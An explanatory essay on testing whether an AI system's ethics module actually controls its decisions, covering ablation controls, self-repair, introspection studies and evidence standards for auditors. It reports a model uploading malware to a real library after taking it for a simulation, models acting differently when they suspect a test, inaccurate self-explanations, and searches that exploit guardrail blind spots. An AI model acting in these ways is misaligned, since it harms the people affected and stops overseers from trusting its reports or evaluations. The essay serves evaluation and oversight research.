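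The other notion concerns what a part does now. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) defines a part's function as a capacity that helps explain what the whole system can do. A worker's function on an assembly line is whatever the worker does that helps explain how the line makes its product. A part doesn't need a history or purpose to have a function in this sense. Millikan points out that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle even though they aren't for anything. But a part must have the capacity, so the broken can opener does not function as a can opener.

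An ethics module that affects nothing still has its proper function, because its designer built it to keep answers ethical. A claim that the module governs the system's outputs needs Cummins's notion of function instead. The designer's intention can't establish that claim because, as Cummins notes, at most the designer's belief that a part will work explains why the part is there. He also lists "complex computers" among the things whose real functions are likely to differ from their intended ones.

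Even Cummins's notion of function is slightly too weak to support a claim of control. A person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although the right kidney could do this alone. Similarly, an ethics module might contribute to every refusal without governing any of them, if the system would refuse just as often without it.

### How training can bypass a module

A part's purpose and its effect can come apart during training because most training scores only the final output. Suppose a small network decides whether to refuse by calculating a score:

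$$s = w_1 v + w_2 r$$

Here $v$ is the ethics module's verdict, $r$ is a signal that reaches the output directly from the user's request, and training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Suppose $v$, $r$ and the correct value of $s$ are all 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Then the training error is zero whenever the weights add up to 1, whether the module decides every refusal ($w_1 = 1$) or none ($w_1 = 0$).

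The outcome may depend on which signal becomes useful first. A new module starts with random weights, so $v$ might be only 0.2 on harmful requests when $r$ is already 1. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its signal, so $w_2$ would grow five times as fast as $w_1$. If both weights start at zero and $v$ stays at 0.2, training ends with $w_1$ at about 0.19 and $w_2$ at about 0.96, and the module supplies about 4 per cent of the score. In a real network $v$ would change too, but training improves the module at a rate proportional to $w_1$ and to the remaining error, so the improvement slows as the direct route reduces that error.

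Something like this happened to the "find" module in the photograph experiments. A bypass is also related to what Mitchell calls shortcut learning, in which a network learns statistical associations that give the right answers for the wrong reasons. The developer may notice the problem only later, when editing the module's rules doesn't change the refusals. A description of the system is therefore more informative if it covers the training objective and the connections as well as the modules.

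### How far a claim should move an opinion

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence $E$ should change the probability that a module governs the system's outputs, $G$:

$$P(G \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(E \mid G)\,P(G) + P(E \mid \text{not } G)\,P(\text{not } G)}$$

Suppose we start with a 30 per cent probability that a designer's module governs the model's outputs. Suppose also that designers sincerely claim control 95 per cent of the time when their module governs and 80 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The second rate is high because a designer who has never tested the module will usually believe that it governs either way. The claim then raises the probability to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.56), or 34 per cent.

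Suppose a module passes a well-designed ablation test 80 per cent of the time if it governs the model's outputs and 5 per cent of the time if it doesn't. All these rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Rate if the module governs | Rate if it does not | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer claims control | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| The designer makes no such claim | 5% | 20% | 10% |
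| The module passes an ablation | 80% | 5% | 87% |
| The module fails an ablation | 20% | 95% | 8% |

An honest designer's claim that a module works is weak evidence, because most honest designers would make it whether or not the module worked. At these rates, the absence of a claim is more informative than its presence, since few designers would stay silent about a module that worked. A second claim from a colleague who has read the same design document would add almost nothing.

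A designer's claim of control is stronger evidence if the designer tested it first. If designers claimed control only after running their own ablations, and so made the claim in just 5 per cent of the cases where it was false, the claim would raise the probability of control from 30 to 89 per cent.

### Designs that leave no other path

Designers can object that the 80 per cent figure is unfair to systems in which every output must pass through the ethics component. An engineer can see from the code that a veto gate controls what reaches the user. In one respect, the code is better evidence than an ablation, because it shows that the gate applies to every input, while an ablation covers only the inputs tested.

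Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has proposed extending this kind of guarantee to the whole process of choosing an action. In what he calls objective-driven AI, the system predicts the results of possible plans and picks the plan with the lowest cost. Engineers would hard-wire some of the costs as guardrails that training can't change. In simplified form, the system chooses

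$$a^* = \arg\min_a \left[\,T(\hat{s}(a)) + \sum_j G_j(\hat{s}(a))\right]$$

where $a$ is a plan, $\hat{s}(a)$ is its predicted result, $T$ is the cost of doing the task badly, and $G_j$ is the cost of violating guardrail $j$. The system can act only through this search, so LeCun argues that it can't get around the guardrails in the way that users get around a language model's safety training. He proposes it as an alternative to today's language models, which don't run such a search when they pick a token.

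The argument succeeds for guardrails that engineers can define in measurable terms, provided the penalties are large enough and the system has no other way to act. A limit on the speed of a robot's arm needs little more than a reliable speed sensor. "Do not harm people" is much harder to hard-wire, because the system must predict what a plan will do to people and recognise when the result is harmful, and for most real situations it would have to learn to do both. Engineers can decide where the guardrail goes in the system and how much weight its output gets, but training determines much of what it detects.

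The search can also make detection errors more dangerous. Suppose that 100 harmful plans would each accomplish a task better than any harmless plan, and that the guardrail has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one. The chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

and the search will then choose a plan that the guardrail missed. The true figure would depend on how similar the plans are, since similar plans would probably fool the guardrail together. But a system that searches for low costs will tend to find plans whose harm its guardrail underestimates.

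It is hard to build a single neural network with no path around the ethics module's judgement. If all information about a request must pass through the module, the module has to transmit the whole request, and later layers can use that information to evaluate the request separately. If the request can bypass the module, another path already exists. A gate placed after the model avoids this problem because it only has to pass or block the finished answer.

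### Constitutions as statements of intention

Some developers state their intentions in documents about how their models should behave. In January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude, which is separate from the lists of rules it uses to train its classifiers. Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" in September. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports on a panel that month where Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank, discussed how well Claude's constitution works.

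Kingsland said that a rule's presence in the constitution was not enough for him to claim that Claude follows it 100 per cent of the time. Companies have little reason to exaggerate their failures, so his statement is more informative than a promise of compliance would be.

In one case, Mythos 5, a Claude model, uploaded malware to a real public software library while trying to complete a task. It had wrongly concluded that it was working in a simulated internet. Someone caught the malware and took it down within an hour, but the upload arguably broke one of the constitution's "hard constraints", the rules that are supposed to hold without exception.

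This shows that the written rule did not guarantee the behaviour, but not that it had no influence on Mythos 5. The model may have applied a rule against real attacks but taken the situation for a simulation, much as Arkin's governor would fail to protect a cemetery that its sensors had missed, even if its rules were right.

Testing a constitution's influence is harder than testing a gate's. Anthropic exposes the model to the document after the initial training on large amounts of text, and the document's effects are spread through the weights, so deleting it afterwards wouldn't change the model. To test a particular rule, a developer would have to train one version of the model with the rule and another without it or with the opposite rule, then compare what they do.

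The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji told the same audience that models remain biased, although both companies' documents warn against bias. In a 2024 study, her lab hinted at users' gender with greetings such as "hi!!" and "yo", and the models advised the apparently female users to ask for $9,000 less in salary. But the study is older than both documents, so it can't show whether they have reduced the bias.

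### Asking the model how it works

Banaji also described asking an early version of ChatGPT about its implicit biases. It replied that it was a white male. A month later, after an update, it gave a six-paragraph answer to the effect that it was a machine and had no bias or tried to avoid it. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates a problem with self-reports. Training can change what a model says about itself whether or not it changes anything else.

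In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and compared the result with the model's own explanation. One part of the computation estimated the size of the sum and another computed its last digit, 5, and together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The sum was right and the explanation was plausible, so only the tracing revealed the mismatch.

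People make similar mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such rationalisations to the findings of experiments from the 1970s, in which Nisbett and Wilson found that people confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

A report can also be accurate without being based on introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training included that description. Lindsey therefore requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes. This dependence must not run through the model's earlier output, since the model could then infer its state by reading what it had written. The model must also represent the state as its own before reporting it, which Lindsey's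 experiments do not test directly.

To test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal states, Lindsey added patterns representing known concepts to Claude models' activations. One pattern was the difference between a model's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text. When Lindsey added it and asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it noticed an injected thought, the model reported something related to shouting before it had written anything that could have given the pattern away. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts about 20 per cent of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

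In another of Lindsey's experiments, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense. The model normally said the word was an accident. When the researchers also added a "bread" pattern to the model's earlier activations, it said the word was intentional. The model's account therefore depended on its internal activity, but its claim that the word was intentional was false, because the researchers had chosen the word.

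In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that such results show a model monitoring itself. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than a change to the activations, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that anyone had altered their activations. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey tested, because outsiders have no access to their activations.

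They also re-examined an experiment that used moral judgements. Earlier researchers had labelled descriptions of good and bad acts according to a model's activations, then shown that the model could learn to predict those labels from examples. This seemed to show that the model had access to its own activations. But when Singh and colleagues shuffled the good and bad labels before deriving the activation measure, so that the measure no longer tracked whether an act was wrong, the model did little better than always guessing the most common label. In the original experiment, it had apparently been judging the acts described in the text, which it could do without access to its activations.

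Some evidence for introspection is stronger. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports a change to its activations and where it locates the change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. OLMo 3 32B chose correctly 89.6 per cent of the time when they made the change at the first layer, and 37.7 per cent when they made a change of the same relative strength six layers later. Guessing would be correct 11.1 per cent of the time.

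The better score may require little self-knowledge, because the altered sentence left an easily detected trace. A linear probe found it 99.1 per cent of the time, and even in the same network before any training, a probe found it 37.2 per cent of the time. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed at this task without wider access to its own computation.

According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make decisions by giving randomly chosen weights to different considerations, and the models then reported those weights accurately. This may be the most encouraging result for an auditor, because a model might similarly be able to report how much weight it gives to possible harm. However, the reports could come from knowledge stored during training rather than from observing the decision as it happens. A model can also report a weight accurately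 without being able to identify which of its parts made the difference.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) proposes a test closer to that question. A researcher alters one known part of a model's computation and asks the model what changed, with sham trials as a control. Without a known change to check against, a true report and a merely plausible one would score the same. Rubin and colleagues cite Ferrara's finding that probes could recover information about such changes even when the models' reports were unreliable.

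The same approach could test a model's claim to have an ethics module. The claim may come from the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation, or from training text about such modules. If the model would make the same claim whether or not the module worked, the claim leaves the probability of control at 30 per cent. A tester could switch the module on and off and, separately, change the prompt's description of it. If the model's answers change with the prompt but not with the switch, they give no information about whether the module is working.

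## How should a claim of control be tested?

Switching off an ethics module is an unreliable test of whether it controls a system's decisions. The decisions can change for reasons unrelated to ethics, and sometimes they stay the same even though the module matters. The following procedure guards against most of these errors, assuming the tester can alter the module and run the system as often as necessary.

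1. **State the claim.** Write down which decisions the module should change, in which direction, and which it should leave alone. "Keeps answers ethical" is too vague to fail a test. "Makes the system refuse to help with fraud without affecting its answers about tax law" is specific enough.
2. **Fix the measures.** Before seeing any results, choose the cases, the number of runs, the smallest effect that would count and the way to score broken replies.
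3. **Remove the module** and run the same cases again.
4. **Run a matched random control.** Remove randomly chosen parts of the same size, several times, and compare the damage.
5. **Force the verdict both ways.** Make the module object where it would approve and approve where it would object, without changing the request.
6. **Repeat the test** on new cases and with a second measure.

The experiment on Command A+ by Salomone and colleagues shows why researchers have to set their limits before they see the results. The Spanish experts met the selectivity limit by 0.002, but missed it by 0.015 on a version of the same model with more precise weights. Anyone who could choose the limit afterwards could have reported either a pass or a failure.

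Testers should also try the procedure on systems for which they already know the correct result. Salomone and colleagues included a model known to have separate groups of experts, but none known to lack them. For an ethics module, both kinds of test case are easy to build. A working veto gate should pass the test, and the same gate with its output disconnected should fail.

### Two systems with the same score

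Suppose systems A and B each face 500 moral cases, each a choice between two actions. Both systems have an ethics module that can object to the action the system is about to take, and the system should then take the other one. Both decide 450 cases as their designers claim, so a behavioural evaluation can't distinguish them.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions with the module in place | 450 | 450 |
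| Correct decisions lost when the module is removed | 15 | 150 |
| Correct decisions lost in random removals (average) | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation of the random removals | 4 | 4 |
| Decisions spoiled in 500 neutral cases | – | 10 |
| Decisions that switch when the module is forced to object | 20 | 480 |

System A loses three more decisions when the module is removed than it does after an average random removal, a difference of less than one standard deviation. Under the rule that Salomone and colleagues used, the loss would have to exceed 20 decisions (the average plus two standard deviations). Forced objections change only 4 per cent of the decisions, and rerunning a model that picks its words partly at random might change that many. The test has therefore not shown that the module controls anything.

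In system B, the loss of 150 decisions is far above the limit, and removing the module barely affects neutral cases. The system also follows 96 per cent of the forced objections. These results are good evidence that the module controls decisions in cases like these.

However, system B still makes 300 of its 450 correct decisions without the module. Although the module can overturn nearly any decision, only a third of the correct ones depend on it, so the designer can't credit it with all 450.

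Another test is to make the module approve everything. If the module works by objecting, this should cause about as many wrong decisions as removing it. If removing it causes 150 wrong decisions and forcing approval causes none, the removal probably damaged something other than the module's verdict.

### What to put in the module's place

An engineer can simply delete a separate program, but to remove a module inside a neural network, they must replace its output with other numbers, because the later layers still need an input. The choice of numbers can determine the result of the test. Suppose a module outputs 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the system refuses whenever the number is above 0.4. If the engineer replaces the output with 0, the system never refuses, but if they replace it with 0.5, it always refuses.

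Zero ablation sets the module's output to 0, which means "harmless" in this system, so the tester forces an approval instead of removing the verdict. Zero can also be a value that the module almost never produces. *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a paper on removing model behaviours, warns that such a zero can act as a strong and unusual signal to the parts that receive it.

Mean ablation replaces the module's output with its average over some set of inputs. If half of those inputs are harmful, the average is 0.5 and the system refuses everything. If a tenth are harmful, the average is 0.1 and it refuses nothing. The result therefore depends on the tester's choice of inputs, even though the module is the same. Mean ablation can also do significantly more damage than setting the output to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in image-recognition networks.

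Resample ablation replaces the module's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. This keeps the values realistic, but some of the replacement verdicts will be right by chance. If 90 per cent of the test requests are harmful, the system will still refuse about 90 per cent of them, and the module will look almost irrelevant even if it controls refusals. Single replacements also give noisy results, so a tester has to average over many.

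Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes. If every input is a moral dilemma, a signal meaning "this is a moral question" survives the ablation. If the module's supposed contribution includes that signal, the replacement inputs should include neutral requests.

One alternative is to ablate with the constant that does the least damage, so that any remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares this method with other kinds of ablation. A simpler precaution is to use two kinds of ablation and see whether they agree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) did this by repeating its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

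Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. The "dose" that a neuron receives is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $v$ is the value the tester puts in, $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two prompts, and $\Delta$ is its value on the second prompt minus its value on the first. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 3 gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, which moves the neuron twice as far as a complete reversal would.

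Ahmad and colleagues used this scale to study how four models judge statements as true or false. In Llama-3-8B, giving a single neuron its value from the opposite statement lowered the model's margin for the correct verdict from 7.78 to 3.67 (summed over the true and false statements). They describe this as about half of the total effect. But swapping all the activations would have changed the margin to −7.78, so the neuron accounts for only about a quarter of the difference between the two statements. On average, the model still favored the correct verdict after the single-neuron swap. Measuring both margins and changed verdicts is useful because a large effect on the margin might change few verdicts.

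### When either of two parts is enough

Redundancy can hide a module's influence. Suppose two checkers screen every request, and the system refuses if either one flags it. Both flag a request for a bomb recipe. If a tester removes either checker alone, the system still refuses because of the other. The system answers only if the tester removes both at once.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would find that neither broke it. He recommends activating parts that are normally inactive as well as removing active ones. Forcing one of the two checkers to object to a harmless request produces a refusal, which reveals that checker's influence.

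The results reverse if the system refuses only when both checkers object. Removing either checker then lets the bomb recipe through, but forcing one to object to a harmless request has no effect. If three checkers decide by majority, neither test on a single checker changes the output, because removing one leaves two objections to the bomb recipe, and a checker forced to object to a harmless request is outvoted. The module in system A could be in this position, so the tests don't prove that the module contributes nothing.

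Testers have to alter several parts at once to find such a module. Testing every pair among 64 parts would take 2,016 experiments. They can run far fewer by removing the suspected part and then testing which of the other 63 have become more important.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this method on GPT-2 small, an early, closely studied language model. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads play a large part in supplying the name. The model's margin for "Mary" over "John" was 2.57, and removing all three heads changed it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well had 1.9 times as large an effect as the separate effects added together.

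Gong and colleagues' method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and used the 16 that disrupted the model about as much as the real set did. This is a stricter test than removing the same number of heads at random. Removing those 16 sets did not expose the backups (an AUC of 0.40, no better than guessing), so the result depended on which heads were missing, not only on how much the model was disrupted.

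Self-repair also occurs in larger models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion weights while it completed factual sentences. When they removed a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the score that the model's preferred word had lost. A layer that directly contributed 10 points would therefore seem to contribute only about 3. The model had not been trained with parts switched off at random, a method that teaches some networks to cope with missing parts.

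The compensation can grow as more parts are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten information-retrieving heads from Pythia-410M, one after another, and the compensation increased. A tester who removed only the first head would have seen little of it.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model when its main parts fail. Gong and colleagues describe dormant parts that become active. Ahmad and colleagues argue that many of these parts were already active and counteracting the verdict, and that they counteract it less when the main signal weakens, which looks like a repair. In the true-or-false task, 52 of the 81 parts they tested behaved this way, and the response was roughly proportional to how much the main signal was weakened. They had chosen the 81 parts for their connection to words such as "true" and "false", so the share may be different elsewhere. On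 either account, removing one part makes it look less important than it is.

None of these experiments involved ethics, and we don't know how much self-repair affects moral decisions. Mueller also cautions that nobody had yet shown that a large language model contains several simultaneous causes that each produce the full effect alone. Effects in neural networks usually add up, so removing a redundant part tends to have a small effect. This may change the margin without changing any decision, which is another reason to measure both.

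### When damage suggests the wrong function

Ablation can also make a part look more specialised than it is. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to a classic computer chip because engineers already know how it works. In one experiment, described in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, they removed each transistor in turn from a simulation of the chip and checked whether three video games would still run. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from loading. But removing some transistors disrupted only one game.

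If removing a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* out of three games, the transistor probably helps with some basic operation, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three that fails without it. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be misleading, because a transistor is a tiny switch and the chip has no part devoted to that game. If a hundred games had been tested, removing the same transistor might have stopped thirty.

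A module whose removal impairs moral decisions could similarly be doing something more basic, such as processing the word "not" or comparing what two people stand to lose. The neutral cases must therefore require the same skills as the moral ones. If system B's 500 neutral cases were requests for recipes, losing only 10 of them would be weak evidence that the module is specific to moral decisions. The same result would be much more convincing if the cases were choices between two parcels under a rule about weight and size.

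Forcing the verdict also helps distinguish a component that governs moral choices from one that those choices only depend on. Removing the part that processes "not" might ruin a system's moral choices, but no setting of that part would make the system reject whichever action it was about to take. In system B, the tester could cause that rejection at will by forcing the verdict.

### How much verdicts change on their own

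A tester also has to know how often the system would change its decisions without any intervention. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from Reddit. They then changed how the prompt presented the dispute or the task, while trying to keep the underlying conflict the same.

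| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| A different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Giving no instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

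The last three figures come from 100 of the disputes. The 55 per cent figure is the least reliable, because another model had to classify free-form advice as one of the five verdicts, and two people who did the same task agreed on only 66 per cent of a sample.

The models' verdicts also varied when the prompt stayed the same. Across three runs of the same prompt, GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts for 3.9 per cent of the disputes, and DeepSeek V3 for 13.4 per cent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within this noise. That baseline is probably too high, since three runs have more chances to differ than one. If a model departs from its usual verdict in 3 per cent of runs, about 9 per cent of sets of three will contain differing verdicts, but a single run after an edit would depart from the usual verdict by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The small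 edits may therefore have had a modest effect, and changes to the point of view clearly had an effect.

These figures are a reason to use the same prompts with and without the module. If the wording differs between the two conditions, that alone could change a quarter of the verdicts. Using different cases also adds sampling error. With 500 cases in each condition and 90 per cent correct, chance alone can produce a difference of about 19 correct decisions in either direction (a 95 per cent margin), so the 15 that system A lost could not be distinguished from chance.

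Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each run, so the tester must also repeat the runs. Suppose a system refuses a request in 90 per cent of runs with its module and 60 per cent without it. A run with the module and a run without it will differ 42 per cent of the time. But two runs of the same version also differ, 18 per cent of the time with the module and 48 per cent without it, so on average 33 of those 42 points are noise. The 30-point difference between the refusal rates is a much clearer measure, and the tester needs many runs to estimate it.

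The choice of cases also affects the result. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the models changed only 8.9 per cent of their verdicts when they had first blamed the other person, but 54 per cent when they had first blamed nobody. A test set of clear-cut cases would make almost any system look stable.

Irrelevant text can change a model's answers even in clear-cut cases, though. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed a short, morally irrelevant story, such as one about a foul smell, before each question. They also asked each question with the answers in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first option. When the right answer was obvious, as with whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30 percentage points on average. The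 stories affected GPT-4.1 less, and in several tests they had no significant effect on it. The other three models tested have only 3 or 4 billion weights, so these results may exaggerate the problem for larger systems.

### Controls for stages made of text

Shaw and colleagues' results are especially relevant to ethics stages that only add text to a prompt. Llama-3.2-3B was less likely to choose the moral action with a story than without one, whether the story was pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. In the clear-cut cases, the average gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most a little over 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's 30-point fall with unpleasant stories would have happened with neutral ones too. If Shaw and colleagues had compared unpleasant stories only with no story, they would have attributed the whole fall to the unpleasantness.

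Deleting an ethics stage removes moral advice, but it also shortens the prompt, reduces the number of model calls and may move the instructions to a different place. Any of these could change the answer, so a tester cannot attribute a different answer to the missing advice alone. The comparison of EthicMind with a plain model did not separate these effects.

A test should replace the ethics stage instead of deleting it. The substitute should use the same model, make the same number of calls and produce roughly the same amount of text in the same position, but on something irrelevant, such as the grammar of the request. If the system does just as well with the grammar report, the moral content did not cause the improvement.

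Another useful substitute for the stage's output is its moral analysis of a different request. This is resample ablation applied to text. It keeps the vocabulary and tone of moral advice but breaks the connection to the case. If the substituted analysis works as well as the original, the stage is acting as a general reminder to be careful, not as an assessment of each case.

The tester can then edit the analysis so that it reaches the opposite verdict, much as researchers plant errors in a model's written reasoning. Changing only the last line is not enough if the rest of the analysis still supports the original verdict, because the model may follow that reasoning instead.

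The test should also control for the ethics stage's extra computation. If the stage takes two additional calls, the plain model should get two more as well, for example to answer three times and take a vote. A designer may still prefer the ethics stage if it only matches the vote, but the result would not show that its moral content caused any improvement.

### What outsiders can find out

Outsiders can usually only send prompts to a commercial system and read its replies. They can measure what the system does by pairing and repeating prompts, and they can sometimes refute a company's claim with a single reply. For example, a reply with working instructions for making a nerve agent would disprove the claim that an ethics module blocks all such instructions.

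Replies alone can't confirm that the module is responsible for the good behaviour, since systems A and B would look identical from outside.

Outsiders can sometimes use a change to a product as a partial experiment. When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on Fable 5 in August 2026, anyone with a saved list of biology questions could have asked them before and after the change and compared the notices about model switching. The comparison would be weaker than an ablation, because a company may change several things in one update, and outsiders can't reverse the change to check.

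A proper test requires more access, though not necessarily the model's weights. For a separate stage or gate, a company could give an auditor a private version of the system with four settings: module on, module off, forced approval and forced objection. The auditor would also need to see the module's verdict on every request and know that the rest of the system stays the same between runs. The auditor should choose the test cases and not show them to the company in advance. Someone would have to confirm from the code or logs that "off" disconnects the module. For a module inside the network, the auditor would also need to change activations and run random controls, which in practice means having the weights or working on the company's computers.

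### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. A model may behave differently if it concludes that the situation isn't real. Harvard Gazette reported that Mythos 5 uploaded its malware after mistaking the real internet for a simulation. A model that correctly recognises a test could also act differently than it does with users, making the results a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

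An ablation offers some protection against distortion from a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because the model sees the same request with and without the module and should be equally suspicious both times. The difference between the runs can still be a true effect of the module under test conditions, but it may not match the effect in ordinary use. If a model refuses every harmful request because it suspects a test, removing the ethics module will change nothing, even if the module is essential to refusals when the model thinks a user is real. If the model instead treats the test as a game and relies on the module to stop it, the ablation could overstate the module's effect in ordinary use.

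To reduce this risk, testers can replay real requests, with the users' permission, instead of using obvious textbook dilemmas. They can also separately analyse the runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. The model may still have recognised the test in some of the remaining runs without writing it down, just as models often use hints that their written reasoning leaves out.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

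A designer doesn't need the whole procedure to support a modest claim. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each common claim about ethics modules.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The system has a separate ethics module. | Code, weights or a prompt that an engineer can single out and alter |
| The module can recognise moral problems. | Accurate verdicts on new cases, including cases where the vocabulary gives no clue |
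| The module specialises in ethics. | Removal harms moral decisions more than matched random removals do, and spares neutral decisions that need the same skills |
| The module can change a decision. | Forced verdicts change decisions more often than repeated runs do |
| The system needs the module. | Removal changes decisions in the claimed direction by more than the matched random control |
| The module governs a stated range of decisions. | Removal and forced verdicts in both directions give the predicted results across that range, on new cases and with a second measure |
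| A gate stops every harmful answer it detects. | Code that leaves no other route to the user |
| A gate stops most harmful answers. | The same code, plus a measured rate of missed answers, including disguised ones |
| The moral content of a prompted stage matters. | Better decisions than with a neutral stage of the same length, position and computing cost |
| Discussion among agents improves decisions. | Better decisions than a vote among separate runs at the same computing cost |
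| The system as a whole behaves ethically. | Paired and repeated prompts over a realistic range of cases, with no claim about which part is responsible |
| The module has no effect. | No change from removal or forced verdicts, alone or together with likely backups, in a test large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters |
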